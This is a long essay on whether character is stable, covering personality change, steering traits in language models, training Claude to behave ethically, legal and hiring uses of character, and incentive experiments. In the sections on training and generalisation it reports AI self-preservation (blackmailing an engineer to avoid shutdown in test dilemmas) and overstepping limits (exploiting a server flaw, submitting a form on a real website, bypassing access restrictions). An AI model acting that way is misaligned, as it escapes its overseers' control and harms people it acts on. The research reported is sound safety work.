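### Months of therapy

*A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention* (Brent Roberts and colleagues, 2017) combined 207 studies of therapy and other programmes to look for lasting change. Over an average of 24 weeks, trait scores moved by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to take an average person to about the 64th percentile. Emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, moved most, by 0.57 standard deviations, enough to take an average person to about the 72nd percentile.

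People often seek therapy when they feel worst, so some of them would have improved anyway. But similar changes appeared in experiments with a comparison group and persisted at later follow-ups. The evidence comes largely from questionnaires, whose scores correlate only moderately with people's average daily behaviour, so the effect on behaviour could well be smaller. Half a year of effort still seems able to change a trait noticeably, though not to transform someone's personality.

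### One word in a prompt

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, play a dictator game with 100 units of money. The prompts differed only in whether they called the model "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". The model gave away an average of 49.1% with the generous prompt and 22.1% with the selfish one.

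Nearly all of this difference came from the word "selfish". The model gave 46.4% with neither word in the prompt. Adding "generous" raised this by less than 3 percentage points, while adding "selfish" lowered it by 24. The averages are calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its most likely answers, and very different behaviour can produce the same average. For example, a model that gave half the money with probability .44 and nothing otherwise would also average 22%.

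Roles have similar effects in repeated games. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) assigned GPT-3.5 roles such as a "ruthless equities trader" or a "selfless philanthropist". The model gave and cooperated more in altruistic and cooperative roles than it did with a neutral description, and less in selfish and competitive ones. In the altruistic and cooperative roles, it also responded to how the other player behaved. But only three of the paper's ten predictions received convincing support, so a role's name is a rough guide to what the model will do.

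Phelps and Russell also mention an earlier study by John Horton, in which personality prompts had the expected effects on newer versions of GPT-3 but had no effect on older ones. So some of what looks like weak character in a model may be skill at following instructions, as with the assigned ADHD personas.

The bankers had no instruction to follow, so a closer equivalent for a model would be to ask it a few questions about banking, without assigning it a character, and then have it report coin toss results that it could lie about.

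### Finding a feature and turning it up

A prompt leaves open what changes inside the model. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called its internal state, which the next layer uses. Researchers can record these numbers and change them while the model is running. Zhang and colleagues did so in five steps:

1. Record the internal state at the end of the generous prompt and at the end of the selfish one, then subtract. If the states were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the difference would be (2, −1). Real states contain thousands of numbers.
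2. Break the difference into parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rebuilds any internal state by adding up a few **features** from a very large stock. Each feature is a direction in the space of internal states, and many respond to a recognisable topic. A feature scores highly if the difference points strongly along its direction.
3. Repeat this with eight more pairs of prompts, using other sums of money and synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". Discard any feature whose score changes sign. The researchers kept the top 2,048 of about 8.5 million features.
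4. Run the generous prompt again, but overwrite chosen features with their values from the selfish prompt. If giving falls, those features affect the choice and don't merely accompany it.
5. Combine the features into one direction and add it to the model's state under a neutral prompt:

new state = old state + α × direction

A positive α pushes the model towards generosity and a negative one towards selfishness. This last step is called **steering**.

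Overwriting one group of 328 features in step 4 lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Overwriting 328 features drawn at random from an unclassified group lowered it by 0.6 points.

The influential features were those more active in mathematics and multi-step reasoning than in judgments about sentiment or stereotypes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness may depend more on deliberation than on automatic responses. But dividing money and solving word problems both involve numbers, so some of these features might just handle quantities. Steering barely changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, which counts against this explanation. However, the puzzles are famous and have one correct answer, so those answers may be harder to shift than a free choice.

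The direction also changed behaviour in games it wasn't derived from. In a trust game, the model as sender normally invested 16.4% of its money. Steering one way raised this to 43.2%, and steering the other way lowered it to 2.8%. Sending money in this game is risky as well as generous, so the direction may also affect caution.

### Features for the Big Five

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, applied a similar method to personality. For each Big Five trait, they had a language model write 500 pairs of reactions. Each pair contained one reaction high in the trait and one low in it, both to the same situation. They then looked for features that were active in many more reactions of one kind than of the other.

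The feature they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the 500 high-conscientiousness reactions and 31 of the low ones. After they reworded every reaction, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature responds to more than particular words. They also turned each candidate feature up and down, and kept it if the model's answers changed in the expected way and stayed coherent. A candidate had to succeed on only one trial question, which is a weak requirement, but a separate benchmark was a harder test.

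In that benchmark, a user describes a situation and asks for advice, and a model picks one of several options. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 picked an option high in the trait.

| | Feature turned down | No change | Feature turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
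| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

All five scores moved in the intended direction, but openness hardly changed. Describing the desired personality in the prompt worked much better for openness, giving 40% and 62%. Prompting also produced a wider range than the feature did for extraversion, but the feature was far more effective for neuroticism.

Another method, which adds the whole average difference between high and low reactions instead of a single feature, raised the neuroticism score to 93%. But only 14% of the answers were still usable, so the model had largely stopped working. The researchers applied this method at the same layer as their own feature, and adding less of the difference or using another layer might have done less damage. The comparison still shows that a large change in a trait score means little unless the answers make sense.

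### Neurons that depend on the topic

Representing each trait with a single feature assumes that a trait such as extraversion has the same internal source in every situation. In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) questioned this by examining neurons, the individual units in a model's layers. They had models answer questions on 30 topics, prompting them once to show a trait and once to show its opposite. For each topic, they labelled a neuron a "situational persona neuron" if it was active at least 10 percentage points more often under one prompt than under the other.

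The lists differed from topic to topic. By one measure, two topics within a single trait could be as far apart as two different traits. Wei and colleagues compare this to the stable if-then profiles that Mischel and Shoda found in people. But the measure used how active the neurons were, and a model uses different neurons to write about cooking and about law whatever its personality, so the differences probably partly reflected subject matter.

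The steering results are a better test. Wei and colleagues compare each new question with the 30 topics and most strongly adjust the neurons for the topics most similar to it. This method scored 9.59 out of 10 for personality expression on an existing benchmark, against 9.43 for a method that ignores topics. On a benchmark they built themselves, the scores were 9.26 and 9.09. Using the topic raised average scores slightly, although scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness fell on the existing benchmark.

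These scores add together how well the model expresses a trait and how well it expresses the opposite. A model therefore scores close to 10 if it can be either very sociable or very withdrawn on request. The score measures how well the traits a model expresses can be controlled, so a model with a strong character of its own might do worse.

### Tracking changes of character during training

In *Persona vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, automated the search for such directions. Given a trait's name and description, a language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait and questions that test for it. The researchers then average the internal states of the model being studied under each kind of instruction and subtract one average from the other, as in step 1 above. They mainly studied malice, flattery and the tendency to make things up.

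The resulting directions could help predict, before the model had written its answer, how strongly a trait would appear. They also tracked unwanted changes caused by further training. Adding the harmful direction during training and removing it afterwards reduced those changes, seemingly because the added direction already supplied the trait, so training did less to build it into the model.

All these experiments show that a tendency can be controlled, but not that the model has it by default. Alcohol makes many people talkative, but that doesn't tell us who is talkative when sober. Llama gave away 46% of its money in the dictator game and invested only 16% in the trust game, yet steering along the same direction could make it more or less generous in both. To show that a feature underlies a trait, researchers would have to measure the feature's activity in many ordinary situations, with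 no persona and no steering, and check that it predicts how the model acts and how it differs from other models.

### Training that gives reasons

Developers want good character to last without a prompt or a steering direction, and to carry over to situations they didn't train on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied this in older Claude models, testing them in fictional dilemmas that reward bad behaviour. In one, a model working as an agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and that it could blackmail the engineer over an affair.

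Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three such dilemmas. The researchers then tried several kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

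The examples in the second row all showed the right action in nearly the same situation as the test, but training on them helped only a little. Adding ethical reasons helped far more. The advice in the fourth row is least like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it. Training on this advice worked about as well as the best training on similar temptations, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better on a broader automated audit.

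The benefit depended largely on the quality of the examples. In the final step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, most of the benefit disappeared (last row).

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good responses.

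The researchers think the original models misbehaved because their safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, so when given tasks as agents, they fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. One piece of evidence is that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name. Another is that, even after the new training, models gave different answers when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought. The Claude character seems to be partly a role that the model can step out of.

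Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. But the models had received different amounts of training on the documents, and more training could have improved both scores without better recall causing less blackmail. The result therefore may not distinguish the models from Hartshorne and May's children, who could know the right answer and still cheat.

The evidence for carry-over is strong for these dilemmas but weaker beyond them. The researchers compared many training sets on the same few dilemmas and favoured those that worked best, so the dilemmas gradually became a less independent test. The broader audit helps check for this, but it too covers a limited range of failures.

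### Where trained character fails to carry over

Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Real incidents support this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The known cases did little harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after more serious break-ins during cybersecurity tests, names two remaining problems with its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in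 pursuit of a narrow task.

Lindsey's judgment is compatible with the results of *Teaching Claude Why*, because training can often generalise poorly while some methods generalise well. The second row of the table is a case of poor generalisation, since thousands of good examples barely changed behaviour in similar dilemmas. Larger sets of examples nearly eliminated the misbehaviour in those dilemmas, but models trained this way still did worse on the broader audit than the model trained on advice.

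In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models and improved their scores for all ten kinds of failure it worked on. Better scores on the benchmarks that guided the training don't show how the models will behave elsewhere, which is a reason to be careful with this result.

The situations also differ in how obviously they raise a moral question, which may matter more than their format. Advising a user about a dilemma and deciding whether to blackmail an engineer both raise one clearly, so reasons learned in one situation can apply in the other. But an agent that can't open a web page may not treat the restriction as a moral question. If training cut misbehaviour from 22% to 1% in recognisable dilemmas but left it at 2% in routine web tasks, tests on dilemmas would show the training carrying over very well, even though researchers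 investigating incidents would keep finding new ones.

Other training may also have the opposite effect. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn to cheat from tasks that reward cheating. A model could learn good reasons for respecting rules in one part of its training and still learn, from thousands of tasks that reward only finishing, to treat restrictions as obstacles.

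## What laws and constitutions assume about character

Lawmakers had to decide how far to trust people's character long before psychologists measured it. Constitutions and rules of evidence can show us what lawmakers assumed about character, but not whether character is stable.

### Designing for knaves

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume repeats political writers' maxim that, in designing a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who cares only about private interest. The designer then arranges the offices so that even a knave serves the public by pursuing that interest. Otherwise, people's liberty depends on their rulers' goodwill, which Hume considers no security at all.

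Hume immediately adds that it is strange for a maxim to be "true in politics, which is false in fact". He is giving a rule of design rather than describing people, just as an engineer can build a bridge for the heaviest lorry without believing that every lorry is that heavy.

He gives two reasons for assuming the worst of people who are mostly better than that. The first, a fairly modern claim about situations, is that people behave worse in groups. Concern for honour restrains someone acting alone, but a party member can count on the party's approval for whatever helps the party.

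The other reason is majority voting. If self-interest sways only the majority of a senate, the whole senate acts as if it had no honest members. Suppose 101 senators vote independently, and each follows private interest with probability .6. The selfish side wins about 98% of the time, but only about 2% if the probability is .4. Voting exaggerates whichever motive is more common, so Hume's argument also depends on his claim that self-interest will always sway the majority, for which he offers little evidence.

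Hume's own main example is awkward for him because its security depends partly on honest people. The House of Commons controlled the money and could have taken over the rest of the government, but it hadn't. Hume's explanation was that the Crown had many jobs to offer its members, and that this influence was enough when combined with the "honest and disinterested part of the house".

James Madison (1788) used the same approach in *The Federalist 51* to defend the proposed US Constitution. He argued that officials in each branch of government should have both the power and a personal motive to resist the other branches: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He wrote that men would need no government if they were angels, and that rival interests can make up for "the defect of better motives".

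Madison's design allows for officials of bad character, but it relies on them having one stable disposition, the desire to defend their own powers. If senators were ambitious in one session and indifferent in the next, their ambition would be a poor check on a president.

### Trusting most people to some extent

A week later, Madison sounded more hopeful. In *Federalist* No. 55, he argues that people are depraved enough to warrant some distrust but also have qualities that justify some confidence, and that republican government depends on those qualities more than any other form does. In *Federalist* No. 57, he says that a constitution should first find wise and virtuous rulers and then take precautions to keep them virtuous. He expects representatives to feel grateful to their voters, take pride in their position, and live under the laws they make. But he thinks these would not be enough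 without frequent elections.

Alexander Hamilton had once quoted the knave maxim from Hume's essay, but in *The Federalist 76* (Hamilton, 1788) he calls it nearly as great an error to assume that everyone is corrupt as to assume that everyone is upright. He accepts that a president might win over a few senators, but thinks it very unlikely that one could buy the whole Senate. In this argument, majority voting protects the public because Hamilton expects a large share of senators to be honest.

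These essays were newspaper articles meant to win support for the Constitution. Their authors stressed vice when defending checks on power and virtue when defending the people who would hold it, so we shouldn't expect a single theory of human nature. The two positions are still compatible, because one can expect officials to be fairly decent and also plan for the ones who aren't.

### Character in the courtroom

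American courts treat character with more suspicion. *Rule 404. Character Evidence; Other Crimes, Wrongs, or Acts* (U.S. Code, 2023) bars the use of a person's character, or of other crimes or acts that suggest it, to prove that the person acted in keeping with that character on a particular occasion. A lawyer may use such acts to prove something else, such as motive or knowledge. If a defendant once stole the key to a safe, a prosecutor may bring up the theft to show that the defendant could open the safe, but not to show that the defendant tends to steal.

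*The Case for Abolishing the Civil Character-Evidence Rule* (Goode, 2024) describes a case in which the rule mattered a great deal. Alan Sandifer, a keen bow hunter, was sitting at his computer with his bow when a metal rod on it pierced his head and killed him. Nobody saw it happen, and his family sued the manufacturer, blaming a design defect. The manufacturer said Sandifer had pulled the string and put his head inside the bow to examine it.

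The family's expert thought the mechanics alone made both explanations equally likely. Six witnesses were ready to testify that Sandifer was careful with bows, and the expert relied on their accounts to conclude that a defect was more likely. The trial court excluded all this testimony and ruled for the manufacturer without a trial. The appeals court agreed that the expert's opinion was inadmissible.

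The evidence could have mattered a lot. Suppose that someone as careful as Sandifer was a third as likely as an average archer to put his head inside a drawn bow, but just as likely to own a defective bow. The odds of a defect would rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and its probability from 50% to 75%.

Even a weak trait could make that much difference. Suppose that carefulness correlates with single acts at only .30, that both follow a bell curve, and that one archer in a thousand would do something so reckless. An archer one standard deviation more careful than average is then about a third as likely to do it as an average one. So a trait that is little help in predicting ordinary behaviour can be more useful for predicting rare extremes. But the bell curve is least reliable at the extremes, and friends and family seldom describe a dead man as reckless.

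Rule 406, by contrast, lets lawyers use a person's habit to prove what the person did on a given occasion. The drafters took their definition from the legal scholar Charles McCormick, who described a habit as a regular response to a repeated, specific situation, such as always taking a certain staircase two steps at a time. The appeals court left open whether the witnesses' testimony about Sandifer could count as evidence of habit. If they had said that Sandifer always relaxed the string before inspecting a part, a court might well have admitted their testimony.

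McCormick thought that people follow their habits far more uniformly than they follow their general character. This view is close to Mischel's conclusion about broad traits and to Doris's idea of local traits, although McCormick relied on experience in court rather than correlations.

The ban has several exceptions:

- A defendant in a criminal trial may offer evidence of good character, and the prosecutor may then answer with evidence of bad character.
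- The defendant may also offer evidence about the alleged victim, such as a violent temper in a case of self-defence. Other rules restrict this in cases of sexual misconduct.
- Either side may present evidence about whether a witness is truthful.
- In cases of sexual assault or child molestation, courts may admit evidence that the accused committed other offences of the same kind.

The rule also doesn't apply when character is itself the point in dispute, for instance when someone sues a car's owner for lending it to an incompetent driver.

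Capra and Richter (2018) report in *Character Assassination* that many federal appeals courts freely admit evidence of a defendant's earlier bad acts, despite the ban on character evidence.

### Two reasons for the ban

Some lawyers defend the ban on character evidence by arguing that traits predict single acts too weakly to be useful, and others by arguing that jurors make too much of them. The drafters' notes in the U.S. Code quote a California commission that made both arguments, calling character evidence "of slight probative value" and possibly "very prejudicial". In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court relied on the second. Justice Jackson wrote that courts exclude evidence of bad character because it is "said to weigh too much with the jury", not because it is irrelevant.

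The exceptions fit Jackson's explanation better. If lawmakers had thought character worthless as evidence, they would have had no reason to let defendants offer it. Courts also admit plenty of other weak evidence, so weakness alone can't explain a ban.

But how much jurors overrate character depends on how weakly it predicts behavior. A juror with the overconfidence Doris describes expects honesty in one situation to predict honesty in the next far better than it does, and so gives too much weight to evidence that has some value.

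Disliking a person can also distort a verdict, even when character predicts nothing, and teaching jurors the true correlations between character and behavior wouldn't prevent this. Goode describes an experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke in which participants read about a driver who was speeding home and hit another car. Some read that he wanted to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he wanted to hide cocaine. The second group was much more likely to name him as the cause of the accident, although his reason for speeding had no bearing on the cause.

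Criminal cases have a further problem, because the police tend to look first at people with a record. The record is then part of the reason the defendant is in court, and a juror who treats it as new evidence of guilt counts it twice.

Goode argues that the usual defences of the ban were written mostly with criminal defendants in mind. He accepts that jurors in civil cases may also overrate character, but thinks judges in those cases should decide case by case whether to admit such evidence. The Sandifer case supports this view because nobody was likely to punish a man for being careful. Jurors might, however, have given the six witnesses extra weight out of sympathy for the family.

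The ban's drafters admitted that its basis "lies more in history and experience than in logic", so it would be a mistake to read it as a theory of personality.

### Decisions based on a long record

Officials in other parts of the legal system rely on the kind of evidence that a jury may not hear. For example, a judge may lengthen a sentence because of an earlier conviction that the prosecutor couldn't use to prove guilt.

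To become a US citizen, an applicant must usually show five years of good moral character. Under the U.S. Code's *Aliens and Nationality*, the applicant must be someone who "has been and still is" of such character. The eCFR's *Good moral character*, the current regulation, requires officials to apply the standards of the average citizen in the applicant's community. A murder conviction rules an applicant out permanently. Other things, including habitual drunkenness, two gambling convictions and 180 days in prison, count only if they fall within the period. But officials may look further back if the earlier conduct seems relevant or the applicant doesn't seem to have reformed.

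Lawmakers and regulators have chosen different periods for different decisions:

| Decision | Past conduct considered |
|---|---|
| US citizenship | Usually five years, sometimes three, and earlier conduct if relevant |
| Admission to the bar in US states | Generally no fixed limit, but recent conduct counts for more |
| US federal sentencing | 15 years for prison sentences of more than 13 months, 10 years for most others |
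| Parole | Usually the whole criminal record, plus conduct in prison |
| Senior posts in British banks | References covering six years, and serious misconduct from any time |

Bar examiners decide whether an applicant has the character to be a lawyer, and the courts have limited how much old conduct can count against them. In 1957 the US Supreme Court overturned New Mexico's refusal to let Rudolph Schware take the bar examination. Schware had used false names and belonged to the Communist Party, but both had ended more than ten years before he applied.

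Bankers must pass a "fit and proper" test before they are appointed. In Britain the test covers honesty, competence and financial soundness. British company law lets almost anyone become a director, but if a director proves unfit, a court can disqualify them for up to 15 years.

All of these rules assume that character lasts for years but can change. That is reasonable for adults, whose self-ratings of extraversion and neuroticism should each correlate at about .90 with their self-ratings of the same trait five years later.

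The contrast with the courtroom also makes some sense. A long record predicts how someone will behave over many years, which is what an immigration official wants to know, much better than it predicts the single act a jury has to decide about. Lawmakers probably didn't reason this way, however, and the records they use consist largely of crimes, which most people never commit, rather than averages of ordinary behaviour. Someone with no convictions in five years may be honest, or may only have met little temptation.

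In August 2025 the US immigration service, USCIS, told officers judging the character of naturalization applicants to look for positive qualities as well as the absence of misconduct. Its memo, *Restoring a Rigorous, Holistic, and Comprehensive Good Moral Character Evaluation Standard*, gives examples including caring for family, education, steady work and paying taxes. USCIS presents this as a return to how officers worked before the 1990s. CLINIC's *USCIS Amends GMC Standard for Naturalization Applicants* disputes that history, describing 235 years of checking mainly for disqualifying conduct. ILRC (2025), an immigrants' rights organisation, argues that the memo contradicts both the statute and the regulation.

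### Worst case, average or individual record

The texts rest on three different assumptions about character:

| Assumption | Where it appears | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Officials may have the worst motives | Hume's maxim, *The Federalist 51* | Set their interests against one another |
| Most people have mixed but tolerable motives | *The Federalist 55*, *57* and *76* | Trust them with power, but hold elections |
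| Individuals differ in lasting ways | Citizenship, the bar, sentencing, parole, banking | Judge each person by past conduct |

Someone who designs an institution for the worst case doesn't need to know anything about a particular official, but a parole board needs to know a great deal about a particular prisoner. The board makes mistakes if the prisoner's record doesn't predict behavior after release. How well institutions have used such records is a separate question from what their founders assumed.

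Rule 404 doesn't fit neatly into the table. It accepts that individuals differ, and takes precautions against the jurors who judge them, somewhat as Hume took precautions against senators.

### What nearly all of these rules take for granted

These different views of character rest on assumptions that are hardly ever stated because they are obviously true of people. They need stating here because they may not be true of language models.

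Laws and constitutions assume that a person remains the same individual over time. The applicant who "has been and still is" of good character has to be one person throughout. An election works as a check only if the representative who broke a promise is the one who later faces the voters.

**The law assumes that others can find the individual.** Applicants for citizenship must normally have lived in the United States for five years and been physically present for at least half of that time. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS to resume personal investigations of immigrants applying for naturalization*, officials planned in August 2025 to resume asking about applicants in the places where they live and work. Character witnesses in court have a similar role to the people questioned in these investigations. In *Michelson*, Jackson described reputation as the shadow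 that a person's daily life casts in the neighbourhood, a description that applies only to someone who lives in one.

**The person who acts bears the penalty.** Prison, disqualification and disgrace deter people because they expect to suffer them personally. For this reason, Madison wanted representatives to live under their own laws, and Hamilton thought a president would be "both ashamed and afraid" to nominate cronies.

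**People give up a lot when they take on a new identity.** A bad record matters only if its owner can't easily drop it. At Solomon Michelson's 1947 bribery trial, the prosecutor asked his character witnesses whether they had heard about his arrest in 1920. A new name might have hidden the arrest, but Michelson would have lost the friends who had known him for thirty years and could vouch for him.

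Madison's checks and balances also depend on different people holding different offices. He wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. If one person secretly made every decision in all three branches, no one else's ambition would counteract that person's.

Most of these assumptions already fit companies poorly. A company can outlast everyone who made its decisions, nobody can put it in prison, and its owners can close it and open another under a new name. Lawmakers have dealt with this partly by regulating the people who run companies, which is why British courts disqualify directors and bank regulators vet named managers.

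## How institutions that rely on character have fared

Employers can check their assumptions about character more easily than courts can. They can test an applicant, wait a year, and see whether the result predicted how well the person works.

### Choosing between two applicants

Many employers use questionnaires to assess character. Some ask about conscientiousness, meaning how organised, careful and persistent a person is. Others, called integrity tests, ask about honesty, including attitudes to theft. Psychologists judge both kinds by how well their scores correlate with later job performance.

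Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that these correlations are considerably lower than psychologists had thought. If a firm hires only high scorers, its staff differ less on the test than its applicants did, which lowers the correlation among staff. Researchers had been raising their estimates to correct for this. But about 80% of the studies tested people already in the job, most of whom had been hired for other reasons, so those studies' results needed little correction.

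The table gives old and new estimates from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column shows how often the higher scorer of two applicants turns out to be the better worker, calculated as ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

| | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Middle 80% of settings | Higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with set questions | .51 | .42 | .18 to .66 | 64% |
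| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 to .57 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .31 | .21 | .02 to .40 | 57% |
| Interview without set questions | .38 | .19 | −.01 to .39 | 56% |

Suppose a shop owner has two applicants for a cashier job and hires the one with the higher integrity score. The owner will pick the better worker about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin.

A chain that hires hundreds of cashiers gets much more from the same test. If it hires only the top tenth of scorers, they will perform about half a standard deviation better on average than randomly chosen applicants. One hire will outperform one random applicant about 65% of the time, but the average of 25 hires will beat the average of 25 random applicants about 97% of the time, because errors in predicting individuals' performance largely cancel out.

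The correlations vary a lot between workplaces, so an employer who buys an integrity test can't be sure it will help much. They are also correlations with overall job performance, so they don't show how well the test predicts theft.

Most of the methods that predict best, such as tests of job knowledge (.40), sample the work itself. Even for conscientiousness, questions about behaviour at work predict slightly better (.25) than questions about behaviour in general (.21). This fits Mischel's view that people are more consistent within one kind of situation than across many. Sackett and colleagues also estimate that combining six methods raises the correlation to .61, enough to identify the better of two applicants about 71% of the time. The conscientiousness score adds almost nothing to the other five methods in that combination.

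### Predicting new offences

A criminal record is a sample of the behaviour a parole board wants to predict, so it should be fairly informative. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics followed people released from prison in 30 states in 2005. Within five years, police had arrested roughly six in ten of those with four or fewer earlier arrests and more than eight in ten of those with ten or more. The difference is large, but most people with short records were also arrested again.

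Risk scores combine a person's record with other facts about them. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) tested COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use, on about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years about 65% of the time. Predicting that no one would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time. A formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions was as accurate as COMPAS.

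Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, COMPAS scored the reoffender higher about 70% of the time. This corresponds to a correlation of about .35, a little above the figure for integrity tests. Such studies count only offences that come to official attention. If police watch people with long records more closely, those records will predict new arrests better than they predict new crimes.

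### Where crime happens

Crime also clusters by place. Weisburd, Zastrow and colleagues, in *Crime concentrations at micro places*, reviewed 47 papers. In the median estimate, half of all crime occurred on 4.5% of streets and a quarter on 1.25%.

Part of this clustering is an artefact of small numbers. *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration* (Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, 2020) gives the example of New York, which has about 120,000 street segments and 300 homicides a year. Even if no two homicides happened on the same segment, 0.25% of segments would account for all of them. The paper also compares real crimes in three cities with crimes scattered at random. Most types of crime still clustered, but less than earlier studies had suggested. Crime was least concentrated in the neighbourhoods with the most crime.

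The clustering of crime by place doesn't show that places matter more than people. A few persistent offenders could commit most of the crime on a high-crime street, and Eck, Lee and colleagues (2017) note in *Compared to what?* that crime is also concentrated among offenders and victims. Better evidence comes from changing the place and seeing whether crime falls.

One way to change a place is to send more police. *The Efficiency of Place Based Policing* cites a review by Anthony Braga in which seven of nine evaluations of policing at crime hot spots found noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. In George Mason University's *Research Focus*, Weisburd reports that in field experiments, crime fell without shifting to nearby areas. If offenders were determined to commit a fixed number of crimes, we would expect many to move a few streets away.

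Police officers also threaten offenders with arrest, whereas an engine immobiliser only stops a thief from starting the car. The European Union required immobilisers in new cars from 1998. Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard (2016) estimate that the devices cut car theft in the Netherlands by about 40%, after allowing for thieves who switched to older cars. A change in the thieves' honesty is unlikely to explain the drop.

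### A fine for late parents

Hume's advice to design institutions for knaves is appealing because such institutions can work whatever people's motives are, as an immobiliser does against a car thief. Fines follow the same approach, since even a selfish person wants to avoid paying them. Gächter (2014) notes that economists long explained obedience to the law by assuming that people care only about themselves.

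In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested a fine for late pickup at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but some parents came late, so a teacher had to wait with their children. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. They removed the fine at the start of week 17. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

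| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

When day-care centres began fining parents who picked up their children late, late arrivals doubled, and they stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. In one, parents had felt that they shouldn't take advantage of a generous teacher, but the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. In the other, parents were selfish all along but had worried about an unknown penalty, such as the centre expelling their child, and the fine led them to believe that nothing worse would happen.

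The second explanation needs fewer assumptions. It accounts for the slow rise in lateness over the first few weeks, as parents tested how much the centre would tolerate. It also explains why lateness stayed high when the fine ended, since parents still had no reason to fear anything worse. The first explanation can account for this only by adding the assumption that people go on treating something as a service for sale after its price falls to zero. The study therefore shows that a small penalty can backfire, but not that it did so by weakening people's conscience.

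### Bowles on incentives and motives

In a 2008 article in *Science* and his book *The Moral Economy* (2016), the economist Samuel Bowles argues more broadly that incentives can weaken people's moral reasons for acting, rather than simply adding to them as economists have often assumed. People may infer from a fine that the behaviour is acceptable if they pay, or that whoever set the fine distrusts them. Living under such incentives for a long time may also change what they value.

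Suppose guilt about being late is as unpleasant to a parent as losing 25 shekels. If a fine of 10 shekels adds to the guilt, being late is as unpleasant as losing 35. If the fine replaces the guilt, the parent loses only 10 shekels by being late, and so will be late more often. A fine of 50 would deter the parent even without guilt. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

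In another experiment, they paid people a flat fee to answer 50 IQ-test questions. Those who were also promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. This supports Bowles better than the day-care study does, because fear of an unknown penalty can't easily explain the result.

Bowles does not conclude that governments should avoid incentives. He contrasts the Haifa fine with Ireland's small 2002 tax on plastic shopping bags, after which bag use fell by more than 90%. A publicity campaign had presented the tax as a way to stop litter, so shoppers had little reason to think paying it made the bags acceptable. But a single successful tax can't show how much the campaign contributed.

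### Punishment among people with mixed motives

Penalties can also support cooperation. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports on 112 students who played a public-goods game in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round, and each token put into the common project returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group.

The students played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with a second stage, in which they saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. Someone who cared only about money would never do so in the last round, because there was no later round in which to earn the money back.

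In groups that stayed together, students contributed an average of 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. The same students played under both conditions, and 53% of them contributed nothing in the last round without punishment, while 82.5% contributed everything in the last round with it. Punishment also raised the average contribution when the groups changed every round, from 3.7 tokens to 11.5.

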